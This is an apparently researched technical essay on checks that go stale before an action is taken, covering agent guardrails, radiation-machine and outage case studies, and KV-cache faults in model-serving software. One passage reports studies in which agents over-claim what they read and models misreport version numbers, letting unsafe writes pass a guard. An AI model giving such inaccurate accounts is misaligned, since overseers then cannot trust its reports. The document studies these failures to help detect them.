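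The cutoff was also uneven. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Yet Google told users in the deletion dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". Google at first declined to treat the delay as a security problem but reopened the report as a top-priority bug in May 2026. Large systems can revoke keys faster. In the same tests, a newer type of Gemini key stopped working after about a minute, and keys for Google's service accounts after about five seconds. But even a few seconds can be enough for an attacker. Leon cites an earlier finding that deleted keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, still worked for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

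### Estimating the exposure

A simple formula connects these delays to the risk for a decision. Suppose invalidating changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the check-use window lasts Δ. Divide the window into n slices so short that at most one change can fall into each. The chance of a change in any one slice is λΔ/n, so the chance that all n slices pass without a change is (1 − λΔ/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−λΔ). The chance of at least one invalidating change is therefore

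P = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

With two such changes an hour, λΔ is one sixth and P is about 15% for a five-minute window, while P is about 0.11% for a two-second window. For short windows P is almost equal to λΔ, so halving the window roughly halves the risk.

When a check reads a copy, Δ has to include the copy's age. If a cache reloads every five minutes and checks happen at random times, the copy is two and a half minutes old on average, and the average risk in this example is about 8%.

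The average length of the window can be misleading if a few windows are very long. Suppose 99 in 100 copies are two seconds old and one in 100 is an hour old. At two changes an hour, the overall risk is almost 1%, about nine times what it would be if every copy were two seconds old. Nearly all of that risk comes from the hour-old copies.

P also accounts only for whether a change occurs, not for how many actions follow it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that when permissions expire after a fixed time (the TTL), the damage after a revocation grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the TTL. With a five-minute TTL, an agent that makes ten calls a minute can make up to 50 calls on a revoked permission, and one that makes 600 calls a minute can make up to 3,000. Limiting the number of calls per permission removes this dependence on speed.

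The formula assumes that changes arrive independently of one another and of the decisions. If the day's 48 changes all fall within one busy hour, the average is still two an hour, but a five-minute window during that hour has a 98% chance of containing a change. If decisions are spread evenly over the day, only about 4% of them have a change in their five-minute window, compared with the 15% that the formula predicts. If the decisions also fall in the busy hour, nearly all of them have a change in their window.

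Changes and decisions often cluster because people read and update the same popular items. At Facebook, "likes" alone accounted for about 60% of the anomalies in links. Heavy write traffic can also slow replication, so λ and Δ may rise at the same time. Engineers can get a better estimate by measuring both during the busiest periods and only for the records their checks use.

If someone can choose the moment of the change, λ has no useful meaning. A dishonest customer could wait until the assistant's refund passes the guardrail, then phone an employee and ask for the same refund. An attacker can also choose the moment of use and try repeatedly. In Leon's trial with the lowest success rate, 5% of requests still worked one minute after the key was deleted. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 60 attempts would give an attacker about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. At the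 rate Leon used, those attempts would take at most 20 seconds.

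## Why the mismatch raises no alarm, and how to detect it

To estimate its exposure, the shop needs to know how often a change invalidates a check before the result is used. It probably doesn't know, because the second refund on order 1182 produces no error. The guardrail logs a pass, the payment tool logs a successful payment, and both entries are accurate.

### Why nothing looks wrong

A typical verdict is a single word, such as "pass", and does not include the version of the order record that the guardrail read. The payment tool therefore has nothing to compare with the live record.

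Monitoring rarely makes up for this, because operators usually measure each program separately. They track how often the guardrail responds, how long it takes and how often it crashes, and do the same for the payment tool. A stale verdict changes none of these numbers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 silent failures from eight weeks of running one agent system, including failures that set off no alarm while every test passed. In the cases that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) collects, the faulty component always reported that it was working, and the error was discovered only through bad output downstream or an outside audit.

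Wrong data can also pass a format check, because an outdated order record has the same fields as a current one. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a test program in which parallel requests updated one shared conversation history. The request that finished last overwrote the other's work, which erased a whole turn of the conversation. The remaining history was still a valid list of messages, and the researchers noticed the loss only because a score for the conversation's continuity dropped sharply. Language models make such errors harder to notice because they can write fluent text from incomplete or outdated input.

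Finally, most mismatches do no harm. Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds a day, the order record changes inside the window for 1% of them, and one in twenty of those changes makes the refund wrong. That is five bad refunds a day. If the shop already corrects about 40 refunds a day for other reasons, and that number normally varies by six or so, five more will not stand out.

### Therac-25, 1986

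The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. It could treat patients with X-rays or electrons, and each mode needed its own beam settings and turntable position. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reconstructs two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed the entry to "e" for electron. She returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed that the parameters were "verified" and the beam was ready. The software had gone wrong in the meantime:

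1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the software set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
2. One routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator changed the mode during those eight seconds. The routine looked for edits only during the first of several delays, so it missed the change.
4. A second routine read the new mode and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
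5. Once the magnets were ready, the first routine found the flag still set and let the treatment go ahead.

The machine therefore combined beam settings from the old prescription with a turntable position from the new one. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked for this combination. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. On 11 April the same sequence gave a second patient a dose that was fatal within three weeks.

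This was silent decoupling. The flag counted as a pass for the prescription as it was when the cursor first reached the bottom line. The treatment used a later version, and nothing compared the two versions. As Leveson and Turner explain, the flag showed only that the cursor had reached that line, not that it was still there.

The machine stopped during each overdose, but its message was misleading. It displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose of 6 units where the operator had requested 202. In March the operator took this for a routine pause and pressed the key to continue. AECL's engineers then tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault, and the centre put it back into service. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger the malfunction, which depended on how fast they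 edited the prescription.

### ChatGPT, March 2023

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains why some ChatGPT users saw other people's data. The company's servers kept user information in a cache and shared a pool of connections to it. On each connection, requests went into one queue and replies came out of another, so a server treated the next reply as the answer to its own request.

If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, that reply stayed behind, and a later request from someone else could receive it. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and caused an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the server accepted another user's data as valid.

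At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. Some users also saw the titles of strangers' conversations.

This case fits the definition less neatly. A user's permission to view an account covers only that user's own record, but the server displayed someone else's, and both records could be current. The meaning of "the next reply" had changed, just as the file behind the name /tmp/X changed in the Unix example. The display was safe only if requests and replies stayed in step, so their pairing was part of the state, and a cancellation gave that pairing a new version that nobody had checked. On that reading it was silent decoupling,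 though an engineer who reserves "version" for successive values of one record could call it mistaken identity. To fix it, OpenAI added the missing checks that data from the cache matches the user who requested it.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

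The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the rules against a definition file that listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces this mismatch to a software release in February. The mismatch did no harm until July because every earlier rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input, reached memory beyond the end of the list and crashed.

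CrowdStrike's validator expected 21 inputs, but no release of the software had ever supplied that many. The validator's verdict was therefore wrong from the start rather than outdated by a later change, so this was a failure of correctness and not silent decoupling. It stayed hidden for similar reasons. The rules had the right format, the mismatch was harmless for five months, and nothing compared the number of inputs the validator expected with the number the software supplied. CrowdStrike has since added that comparison when it builds the software and again when the software runs.

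### Logging both versions

The most direct way to find silent decoupling is to record which versions the check read and which versions the decision used. For order 1182, the two log entries might look like this:

| Log entry | Order record | Refund policy | Customer's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, at the check | 17 | 4 | 9 |
| Payment tool, just before paying | 18 | 4 | 9 |

A program that matches the entries by request number can then report that the order record changed. The payment tool has to read the version and update the record in one atomic step. Otherwise the record could change between the read and the update, and the log would wrongly show a match.

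The log must also include searches that found nothing. The guardrail, for example, approved the refund because it found no earlier one. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent's tool calls ahead of time and rechecks both the files each call read and the files it looked for but did not find. The system traces these reads automatically because a shell command does not show which files it will open.

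Asking the agent what it read is less reliable. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents software for reconstructing agents' reads, reports an over-claim rate of 32% for agents' own accounts when a language model judged them and 49% when people did. Models can also misreport version numbers. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that compared the live record's version number with the one in the model's proposal. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. In 4.9% of decisions across three models, the wrong number happened to match the new version, and the guard let an unsafe write through. When the software that had served the read supplied the number instead, no unsafe write got through in the same tests.

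### Searching the logs for known errors

Logs from several agents soon become too long to read by hand. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) presents programs that search them for four kinds of error. Each log record covers one operation in three phases: an agent reads shared data and the list of available tools, the model generates a response, and the agent commits its changes.

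| Error | What the detector looks for |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changed an item after this agent read it and before this agent committed |
| Phantom tool | The agent planned to use a tool that had left the list by the time it committed |
| Causal cascade | An operation still stands although it relied on another that the system has cancelled |
| Tool-effect reordering | The agent's actions took effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them |

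Stale generation is the closest to silent decoupling. Let operations i and j belong to different agents, and let c be an item that i read and j wrote. The detector reports an error if

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

and the value of c that i read differs from the value that j wrote.

Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs, to show that the detectors find every case that meets the formal definitions and report no others. The causal-cascade detector is less precise because an ordinary log does not record which operations relied on a cancelled one. It instead looks for values that no surviving operation wrote, which catches every cascade but also flags harmless reads of data that was there from the start.

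How often the detectors find something depends mostly on how the agents share data. Khan built six scenarios from the public templates of two agent frameworks and ran each 100 times with the model GPT-4o. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions in the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions in the other five. Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 agent logs and found no stale generation in the 600 that the software could convert. With 95% confidence, the rate in logs of this kind is below 0.61%. But few of the logs came from agents that read and then changed shared data, so the result is weak evidence about systems that do.

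The proofs guarantee only that the detectors match their definitions, which may not cover every danger. The stale-generation rule compares values, so if a manager withdrew an approval and replaced it with an identical one, the rule would miss the change if the log held only the replacement. The rule also assumes a single shared store with no lagging replicas.

For the rule to work on a guardrail, the log has to record the guardrail's read and the tool's payment as one operation. If the log records the check as a separate operation, that operation ends when the guardrail returns its verdict, and the rule doesn't cover any change between the verdict and the payment. Khan's tests found a related gap in a common database method, which rechecked an agent's reads only if the agent also wrote something. The method missed stale generation in 3 of 100 sessions in which an agent read a ticket and passed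 on its judgment without writing anything. It also wouldn't recheck the reads of a guardrail that only reads and returns a verdict.

The agents' transcript can't reliably replace a log of effects. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, runs the tool calls from one model response at the same time. Khan used it to run GPT-4o mini on a five-step task that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. The transcript listed the results in the correct order every time, but in 22 of 30 runs the steps took effect in the wrong order, and in some the traffic started before the database existed. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, but the framework and the model's calls were real.

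Some errors of this family have reached real products. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list appeared while the agent worked and vanished when it finished, because a later step had overwritten the list with an empty value. No safety check was involved, but the loss was also silent. LangGraph does raise an error when two parallel steps write to the same item, and Khan found that message in the issue trackers of 34 outside projects. Searching for an error message cannot find the silent cases. Nobody knows how common they are in production, and Khan found no deployed framework that keeps an agent working from an old reading throughout a long generation.

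### Replaying old verdicts

A mismatch in the log shows that something changed, but not whether the change mattered. To find out, the shop can take a sample of past approvals, rebuild the state as it was just before each payment, and run the same guardrail on it. If the guardrail now blocks a refund that it once passed, the original verdict may have been out of date by the time of payment.

A guardrail built on a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the shop should also replay each approval on the state the guardrail originally read. Suppose that in replays of 1,000 approvals, the guardrail blocks 12 on the original state and 30 on the state at payment. Then about 18 of the blocks are due to changes between the original check and payment. Comparing the text the model generates in the two cases would be a poor test, because the text can vary even when nothing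 relevant has changed.

Replay requires the old data. The shop can rebuild its own records if it keeps a history of changes, but it cannot recover what a parcel company's tracking page showed last Tuesday unless it saved a copy. The sample should also include approvals whose versions matched, since the log may have left out something the refund depended on.

Khan applied the same idea to agents' decisions. He took cases of stale generation from the logs and reran the agent with the current value to see whether its decision changed. It changed in all 43 cases for a reviewer that assessed a shared document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer that could also rely on other information, and in none of 100 for an editor that wrote its own text regardless. In all of these cases the agent had read an item before anyone had filled it in, so the test doesn't show how agents react to a value that is merely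 out of date. In a separate, controlled task that did test outdated values, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. An operator who counts every mismatch as a failure will therefore overestimate the harm by an amount that depends on how each agent uses the data.

### Making the change happen on purpose

Logs and replays show only what has already happened, so they may miss a dangerous change that is rare. In a test, engineers can make the change themselves at the worst possible moment. Zheng and colleagues did this with a database, changing a record after an agent's action had passed its check and just before the write. A program that checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step made unsafe writes in 45.5% of decisions, the same rate as a program that did not check at all.

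They also ran each action with a harmless change in the same place. Without that second test, a guard that blocks every action would get a perfect score.

Ordinary tests tend to miss these faults because the test conditions are too regular. AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54 until Hager told them how fast to type. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st field. In Khan's experiment with LangGraph, the steps never took effect in the wrong order when every simulated tool took the same time to run, so a test with identical delays would have missed the fault. Useful tests vary the delays, cancel requests halfway and change each input that the check depends on. These tests show which changes a system can withstand, but the shop still needs its logs to find out how often those changes occur.

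### When detection comes too late

An audit can find the second refund only after the payment tool has issued it. The shop may be able to ask for the money back, but nobody can recall an email or undo a dose of radiation. After its incident, OpenAI searched its logs and notified the affected users, but it could not take back what strangers had seen. It also could not rule out that a few confirmation emails had gone to the wrong people before 20 March.

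Detection can still prevent repeats, and faster detection prevents more of them. If the shop compares its logs every night, a fault that appears in the morning can affect a full day of refunds. In Tyler, the centre treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day after the first accident, and the second accident happened three weeks later.

To prevent the first bad action, the comparison has to run before the commit and be able to block it. An older machine, the Therac-20, shared the software fault behind the Tyler accidents but had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students used it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, eventually traced this to the students' unusual editing and the same fault. Leveson and Turner call the fault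 "just a nuisance" on that machine.

A comparison in the right place can still fail silently. In January 1987, a different fault in the Therac-25 injured a patient in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed a button at that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value, and it added a hardware circuit to guard the turntable's position. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, Leveson observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, which removes some of the independence that protected patients on the Therac-20.

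## Model-serving software: caches, adapters and interrupted loads

The log entries for order 1182 left out one copy of the state, which exists only inside the software that runs the model. A guardrail screens a conversation by reading its text, but the model works mostly from numbers that the serving software computed earlier from that text and kept in memory. If the numbers no longer match the text, the guardrail can correctly pass the text while the model acts on something else.

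### The key-value cache and its index

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To produce the next token, the model compares the latest token with the keys of all the earlier ones and combines their values, weighted by how well each key matches. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. Serving software therefore stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. The prefill stage fills this cache for the prompt, and the decoding stage generates the answer.

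Many requests begin with the same text. Every conversation with the shop's assistant, for example, starts with the same instructions and list of tools. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, explain how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, avoids computing this shared beginning, or prefix, more than once. It divides the cache into blocks and gives each block a hash, a short code computed from its inputs:

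hash of block i = H(tokens in block i, hash of block i − 1, other identifiers)

Since each hash includes the previous one, a match on one block means all the text before it matches too. The other identifiers can include a salt, a value that operators set to keep different customers' blocks apart. When a request arrives, vLLM looks up its hashes in an index and reuses every block it finds.

This lookup is a check that passes on a hit, but it covers only the text and a few identifiers. A hit doesn't show whether a program finished writing the numbers into the block or which version of the model's weights produced them.

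The software also has to track each token's position in the text, which the model needs as input. vLLM's scheduler runs on the host, the server's ordinary processor, and counts how many tokens of each request it has handled. The GPU, the chip that runs the model, separately stores the position of the next token. The two records should agree, but after an interruption the software may correct only one of them.

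### An interrupted load and the wrong customer

Zhang and colleagues tested vLLM together with LMCache, a program that stores KV caches outside the GPU and loads them back when a request needs them. Two tenants, or customers sharing a server, sent prompts that began with the same 256 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. The researchers called them ALPHA and BETA and interrupted the load for ALPHA halfway:

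1. The load stopped after 128 tokens, and LMCache reported the failure to vLLM.
2. vLLM prepared to recompute ALPHA's missing part but left the hashes for all 256 tokens in the index.
3. BETA's request arrived. The lookup found all 256 tokens, so vLLM did not compute them, although no program had filled the last 128 positions.
4. The model, answering BETA, generated a tool call that named ALPHA as the tenant.

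This happened in 10 of 10 runs. Without the fault, the model named BETA in 10 of 10 runs, and it did so again after the researchers repaired the software.

The researchers recorded these calls but did not execute them. They distinguish three levels of severity: a program uses invalid state, a model generates a call with the wrong target, and a tool carries out an unauthorized action. The experiment reached the second level. To reach the third, it would have needed a tool that takes the tenant's name from the model's call instead of from the login. If the shop's payment tool worked that way, it could refund the wrong customer.

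The experiment also showed no leak of ALPHA's data. ALPHA's private value appeared in none of the 71 outputs for BETA that the researchers examined, and the wrong calls still contained BETA's own value. The model wrote the name as "Alpha". The prompt listed ALPHA first among three tenants, in the half of the prefix that had loaded correctly, but the researchers did not establish why the model chose that name. Nothing suggests that an attacker could choose the target.

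An attacker could, however, help cause the fault, because any customer can cancel their own request while a load is under way. The unwritten blocks were still in the index when the later request finished, a median of 204 milliseconds after vLLM processed the failure report. That interval is long enough to hit without precise timing.

All ten wrong calls passed a format check because the format allowed any text as the tenant's name. A guardrail that compared the name with the logged-in customer would have caught them. A guardrail that checked only BETA's prompt would have correctly passed it, because the text was harmless. This would have been a case of silent decoupling, because the model would then have generated its call from a state that did not correspond to that text, and nothing compared the two.

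The result depended on how vLLM was set to handle a failed load. It can recompute the missing part, as it did here, or end the request with an error. When it ended ALPHA's request, it also removed the unwritten blocks, and BETA's tool call was clean in all 30 runs across three versions of the software.

### Validity at the moment of use

Zhang and colleagues use these cases to define consumer-time validity precisely. A consumer is any component that reads state or carries out an action. A consumer event e has four parts (c, o, a, t), in which component c performs operation a on object o, and t is the point at which c checks o and relies on it. A contract, written in advance, gives the set of conditions Φ(e) that the event must meet. The event is valid if every one of them holds:

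CTV(e) ⇔ φ(e) is true for every φ in Φ(e)

The set must not be empty, because otherwise an event could count as valid when nobody had specified anything to check. If the component cannot establish all of the conditions, it should refuse or recompute. The object can also be a permission, as in the approved file write that destroyed another session's newer work.

For a cached prefix, the researchers tested three conditions. Let r be the number of cached positions that the new request reuses.

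1. Same text: the r cached tokens are the first r tokens of the new request.
2. Same position: the host and the GPU agree on where the new text begins, or p(host) = p(GPU).
3. Finished writing: [0, r) ⊆ V, where V is the range of positions that the producing program has verifiably completed.

A hash match establishes only the first condition. In BETA's case, the third condition failed because r was 256 and V ended at 128, and the second failed too. To recompute ALPHA's missing part, vLLM moved the host's counter back from 288 to 128 but left the GPU's counter at 288, so later steps ran 160 positions too far ahead.

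The definition gives only the form of the requirement, so engineers still have to work out the conditions for each component. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their three conditions are sufficient, and they add a fourth for failure reports that arrive late. By then, vLLM may have given the block to another request, and a report that identifies the block only by its number can make vLLM discard or rewind that request's work. This is another form of the ABA problem. The remedy is to increase a generation number each time vLLM reassigns the block and ignore any report with an old generation number.

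### Why one repair was not enough

The fault has two obvious repairs. Eviction removes the unwritten blocks from the index, and a position rewind moves the GPU's counter back to match the host's. The researchers tried every combination, with ten runs of each:

| Repair | Cached tokens reused | Unwritten positions kept out | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 256 | No | No |
| Eviction only | 128 | Yes | No |
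| Position rewind only | 256 | No | Yes |
| Both | 128 | Yes | Yes |

Within each row, all runs gave the same result. With eviction alone, BETA reused only valid data, but the text that followed was still corrupt because the positions were wrong. With the rewind alone, the text was correct even though 128 of the reused positions had never received their data.

Each partial repair would also have passed a reasonable test. The eviction would have passed a test that counted reused tokens, and the rewind would have passed one that compared the output with a clean run.

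vLLM's contributors had already reported parts of the problem and proposed a fix. Zhang and colleagues compared the unpatched program, the proposed fix and their own repair in seven situations that involved a fault:

| Version of vLLM | Fault cases handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Unpatched | 0 of 7 |
| Proposed fix | 2 of 7 |
| The researchers' repair | 7 of 7 |

The proposed fix worked when the interrupted request was still running or waiting for its load. In three of the other cases, the scheduler had paused the request, for example to free memory, and the fix did not search paused requests. In the last two cases, reports about blocks arrived after the blocks had been reassigned. The researchers' repair keeps track of which request held which block, even after a request pauses, and uses generation numbers. All three versions also passed seven control cases that had no such fault, so the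 repair didn't succeed simply by discarding everything.

These tests ran vLLM's real scheduler with simulated loads and model outputs, so they checked its bookkeeping but not the contents of GPU memory. Contributors closed the proposed fix in November 2026 without adding it to vLLM. They did the same with a later fix that also handled paused requests.

Operators can avoid some of these faults without new code. They can turn off prefix sharing, but then the server has to process each long prompt from the start. In one measurement, this took 294 milliseconds for 8,192 tokens, compared with 31 milliseconds when the server could reuse the beginning. They can also give each tenant a separate salt, which still allows sharing within a tenant but prevents one tenant from reaching another's unwritten blocks. This does not protect a tenant from its own interrupted loads.

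### Why the model's output is a poor test

Engineers often check serving software by comparing its output with that of a clean run. Zhang and colleagues showed that this test can fail when nothing is wrong. In two fault-free runs, the model processed a request alongside others, and the output diverged from the reference at token 30, even though hashes of the cached data matched the reference in all 28 layers.

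The difference came from rounding. The model used BF16, a 16-bit number format with limited precision, so the result of a long sum could depend on the order of the additions. That order depended on which other requests the GPU was processing. When the researchers switched on a mode that fixes the order, all 128 tokens matched.

The test can also pass when something is wrong, as it did with the position rewind. In 30 of 100 runs with injected faults, comparing outputs gave the wrong answer about whether the request had reused unwritten data. Counting cache hits also gave the wrong answer in 30 runs, but about whether the continuation was correct, which the count could not show.

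Reading the scheduler's records worked better. They show which positions a program finished writing, who owns each block and, with an added counter, how far the GPU has progressed. Collecting them took about 26 microseconds of processor time per step. But the records can be wrong, and they can be confirmed only by checking the cached data. Hashing that data added 4.3% to response times for one layer and 26.3% for all 28.

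### Deleted turns that remain in use

Similar mismatches occur within a single conversation. In an archived application built on the Chinese model ChatGLM2, deleting a turn removed it from the visible transcript but not from the KV cache. The model continued to use the deleted turn in all 9 runs. A guardrail that reviewed the transcript after the deletion would have passed the conversation without checking all the text the model was using.

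Emptying the cache did not solve the problem, because the application then sent the model only the latest message, so the turns the user had kept were also lost. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge a repair by whether it excludes invalid state, preserves valid state and lets the task finish. In all six tasks, emptying the cache met only the first requirement, while rebuilding it from the remaining transcript met all three.

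Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, had a related fault. After a user rewound a session, the agent's view correctly left out the later turns. But the program that saved conversations to long-term memory read the full event log, and in 6 of 9 histories it stored turns that the user had undone. Filtering the log solved this, except for turns that another store had already saved before the rewind. The coding agent Cline passed all five of its tests, so the method does not flag every system.

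These experiments show that the faults are possible, but not how often they occur. The researchers injected the interruptions at fixed points, tested particular versions of each program and used small models, the largest with about six billion parameters. In the main set of vLLM tests, 25 of 126 launches failed to finish, for reasons the researchers did not determine, and the results cover only the launches that finished.

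### A leak in production

At least one fault of this kind has affected customers. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 responses from a model served by Cloudflare, a US internet infrastructure company, contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces the incident to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, another open-source serving program.

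Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, describes how GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's Workers AI returned other people's data. Cloudflare ran prefill and decoding on separate groups of GPUs and sent the KV cache from one to the other. It allowed prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill machines could hold only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the difference and expected SGLang to return an error for prompts too long for the cache.

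SGLang did reject these prompts, but it replaced each one with a one-token placeholder that continued through the system. The prefill machine wrote one page of cache, but the decoding machine read every page that SGLang had reserved for the original prompt. Serving programs usually overwrite old pages without erasing them, so the other pages still held data from earlier requests. The customer received a fluent answer containing someone else's text instead of an error.

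Zhang and colleagues reproduced a related fault in SGLang. In both runs of the unpatched version, the prefill side sent on cached data and a substitute token for a request that SGLang had rejected. It waited until SGLang had accepted the request in both runs of a patched version.

The length check correctly returned a block, but the decoding machines went ahead anyway. This incident is not quite silent decoupling, because there was no passing result to become outdated. As in silent decoupling, though, nothing compared the pages that the decoding machine read with the pages that the prefill machine had written. SGLang has an option to make this comparison with a checksum, a short code computed from the data. The option is off by default because it slows the system down, and it does not yet work for every type of model.

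Cloudflare's tests before launch checked status codes and speed, not the content of the answers. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July as a source of garbage output. It looked like a correctness bug then, but by the end of August it was a breach of confidentiality, because the leftover data now belonged to other people. An outside security researcher alerted Cloudflare on 8 September, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, and the company fixed the fault the next day. Cloudflare found no sign of deliberate exploitation.

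SGLang's developers have since described a wider class of such faults. If a customer cancels a request while the prefill machine is still sending data, the late writes can land in memory that now belongs to someone else's request. According to Cornelißen, this affected standard configurations with separate prefill and decoding from early 2025 onwards.

### When the adapter changes

A model's weights are also part of the state, so updating them can make a complete, correctly written cache out of date.

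Many operators specialize a model with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The most common kind is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If X is the input to a layer and W the model's original weights for keys, the layer computes

K = X(W + Δ)

where Δ is the adapter's contribution. An update replaces Δ with a new Δ′, but the keys in the cache still come from the old one. The damage also spreads upwards, since a change in an early layer alters the input X of every layer above it. Keys there go out of date even if the update did not touch those layers' own weights.

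vLLM's hash includes the adapter's identifier, so two different adapters do not share blocks. The inputs that Li and colleagues list do not include a version number, however. If an operator updates an adapter and keeps its identifier, the old blocks still match unless the operator also empties the cache. Replacing a whole model behind an unchanged name creates the same problem in every layer.

Stale caches matter most for systems that keep learning while they serve users, such as an assistant that adjusts its adapter after each correction. *CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when such a system keeps its old cache. The researchers had the model process a long prompt under one version of an adapter, updated the adapter up to 32 times, and compared answers from the old cache with answers from a new one.

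One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the next token x with a new cache, and q(x) is its probability with the old one. A divergence of zero means that p and q are identical. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the divergence stayed below 0.007 for up to four updates. After 32 updates, it reached 3.8 on one set and 5.4 on the other.

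The quality of the answers suffered too. These are the scores for the same two sets, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match with the expected answers:

| Question set | Before the updates | After 32 updates, new cache | After 32 updates, old cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7.07% | 16.36% | 7.01% |
| 2WikiMQA | 9.07% | 12.80% | 8.67% |

With the old cache, the model's answers were no better than before the updates. The server would still have reported the new adapter as active, which was true in a sense.

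### Recomputing, migrating or repairing the cache

The safest response to an update is to discard the old cache and compute it again. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LOCAL*, do this in a system that trains and serves an agent on a single consumer GPU. They add the adapter's version to the key for each cache entry:

key = (tokens, context, adapter, adapter version)

An entry from an older version then no longer matches, so the system cannot reuse it by mistake. Updating one adapter leaves the other adapters' entries valid.

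The drawback is a delay for the first request after an update, when nothing is cached. To reduce it, the system keeps serving the old adapter until it has cached the most frequently used prefixes for the new one. In tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, this cut the average prefill time for those first requests from 1.06 to 0.79 seconds. For the slowest 1%, it fell by 25.6%, from 1.21 to 0.90 seconds. The gain was moderate because only about a fifth of the typical first request's prompt was already cached.

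A second approach is to convert the old cache into the one that the new adapter would have produced. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, make this possible by restricting the adapter to the model's last block of layers. The input u to that block then never changes for a given text. LoRA also splits the adapter's contribution into two smaller matrices, B and A, and for keys and values the researchers let only B change. For each token the system stores k₀, the key without the adapter, and z = Au. When an update brings a new matrix B′, the new key is

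k′ = R(k₀ + sB′z)

where s is a fixed scale and R encodes the token's position. Values work the same way without R. The system then reprocesses only the latest token and puts the new adapter, the cache and the next-token scores into service in one atomic step. Before it does so, it checks whether any conversation has grown in the meantime, and if one has, it rejects the prepared update. This is a comparison of versions at the commit.

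With 32 conversations of about 8,000 tokens each, migration was 69 times as fast as recomputing everything. Keeping the extra data slowed decoding by about 4.8%, although most of that came from safeguards that any such system would need. Updates are only a small part of the work, so the overall saving was just 16% with an update every 32 tokens and 4% with one every 128. Huang and colleagues estimate that the saving disappears with an update about every 600 tokens.

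They prove that the result equals a full recomputation if the arithmetic is exact and the adapter is restricted in this way. In practice, rounding causes small differences. They tested the method with random updates, so it is not known how well such an adapter would learn.

Cao and colleagues took a third approach, recomputing only the layers that need it. They tested 72 combinations of update type, version gap size and random seed. The old cache was good enough without changes in 37 of them, recomputing some of the affected layers was enough in 18, and all the affected layers had to be recomputed in the other 17.

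Their system records which adapter version produced each layer of the cache. After an update, it measures how far the adapter has moved since then and multiplies this distance by each layer's sensitivity, which the researchers estimated in advance. If the result reaches 1 for any layer, the system recomputes everything from the first affected layer up to the last one over the threshold. The researchers also prove that the error, measured as KL divergence, is at most T²/4, where T is the total influence of the outdated layers on the model's next-token scores. Measuring T requires the recomputation that the method is meant to avoid, so the running system relies on its estimate.

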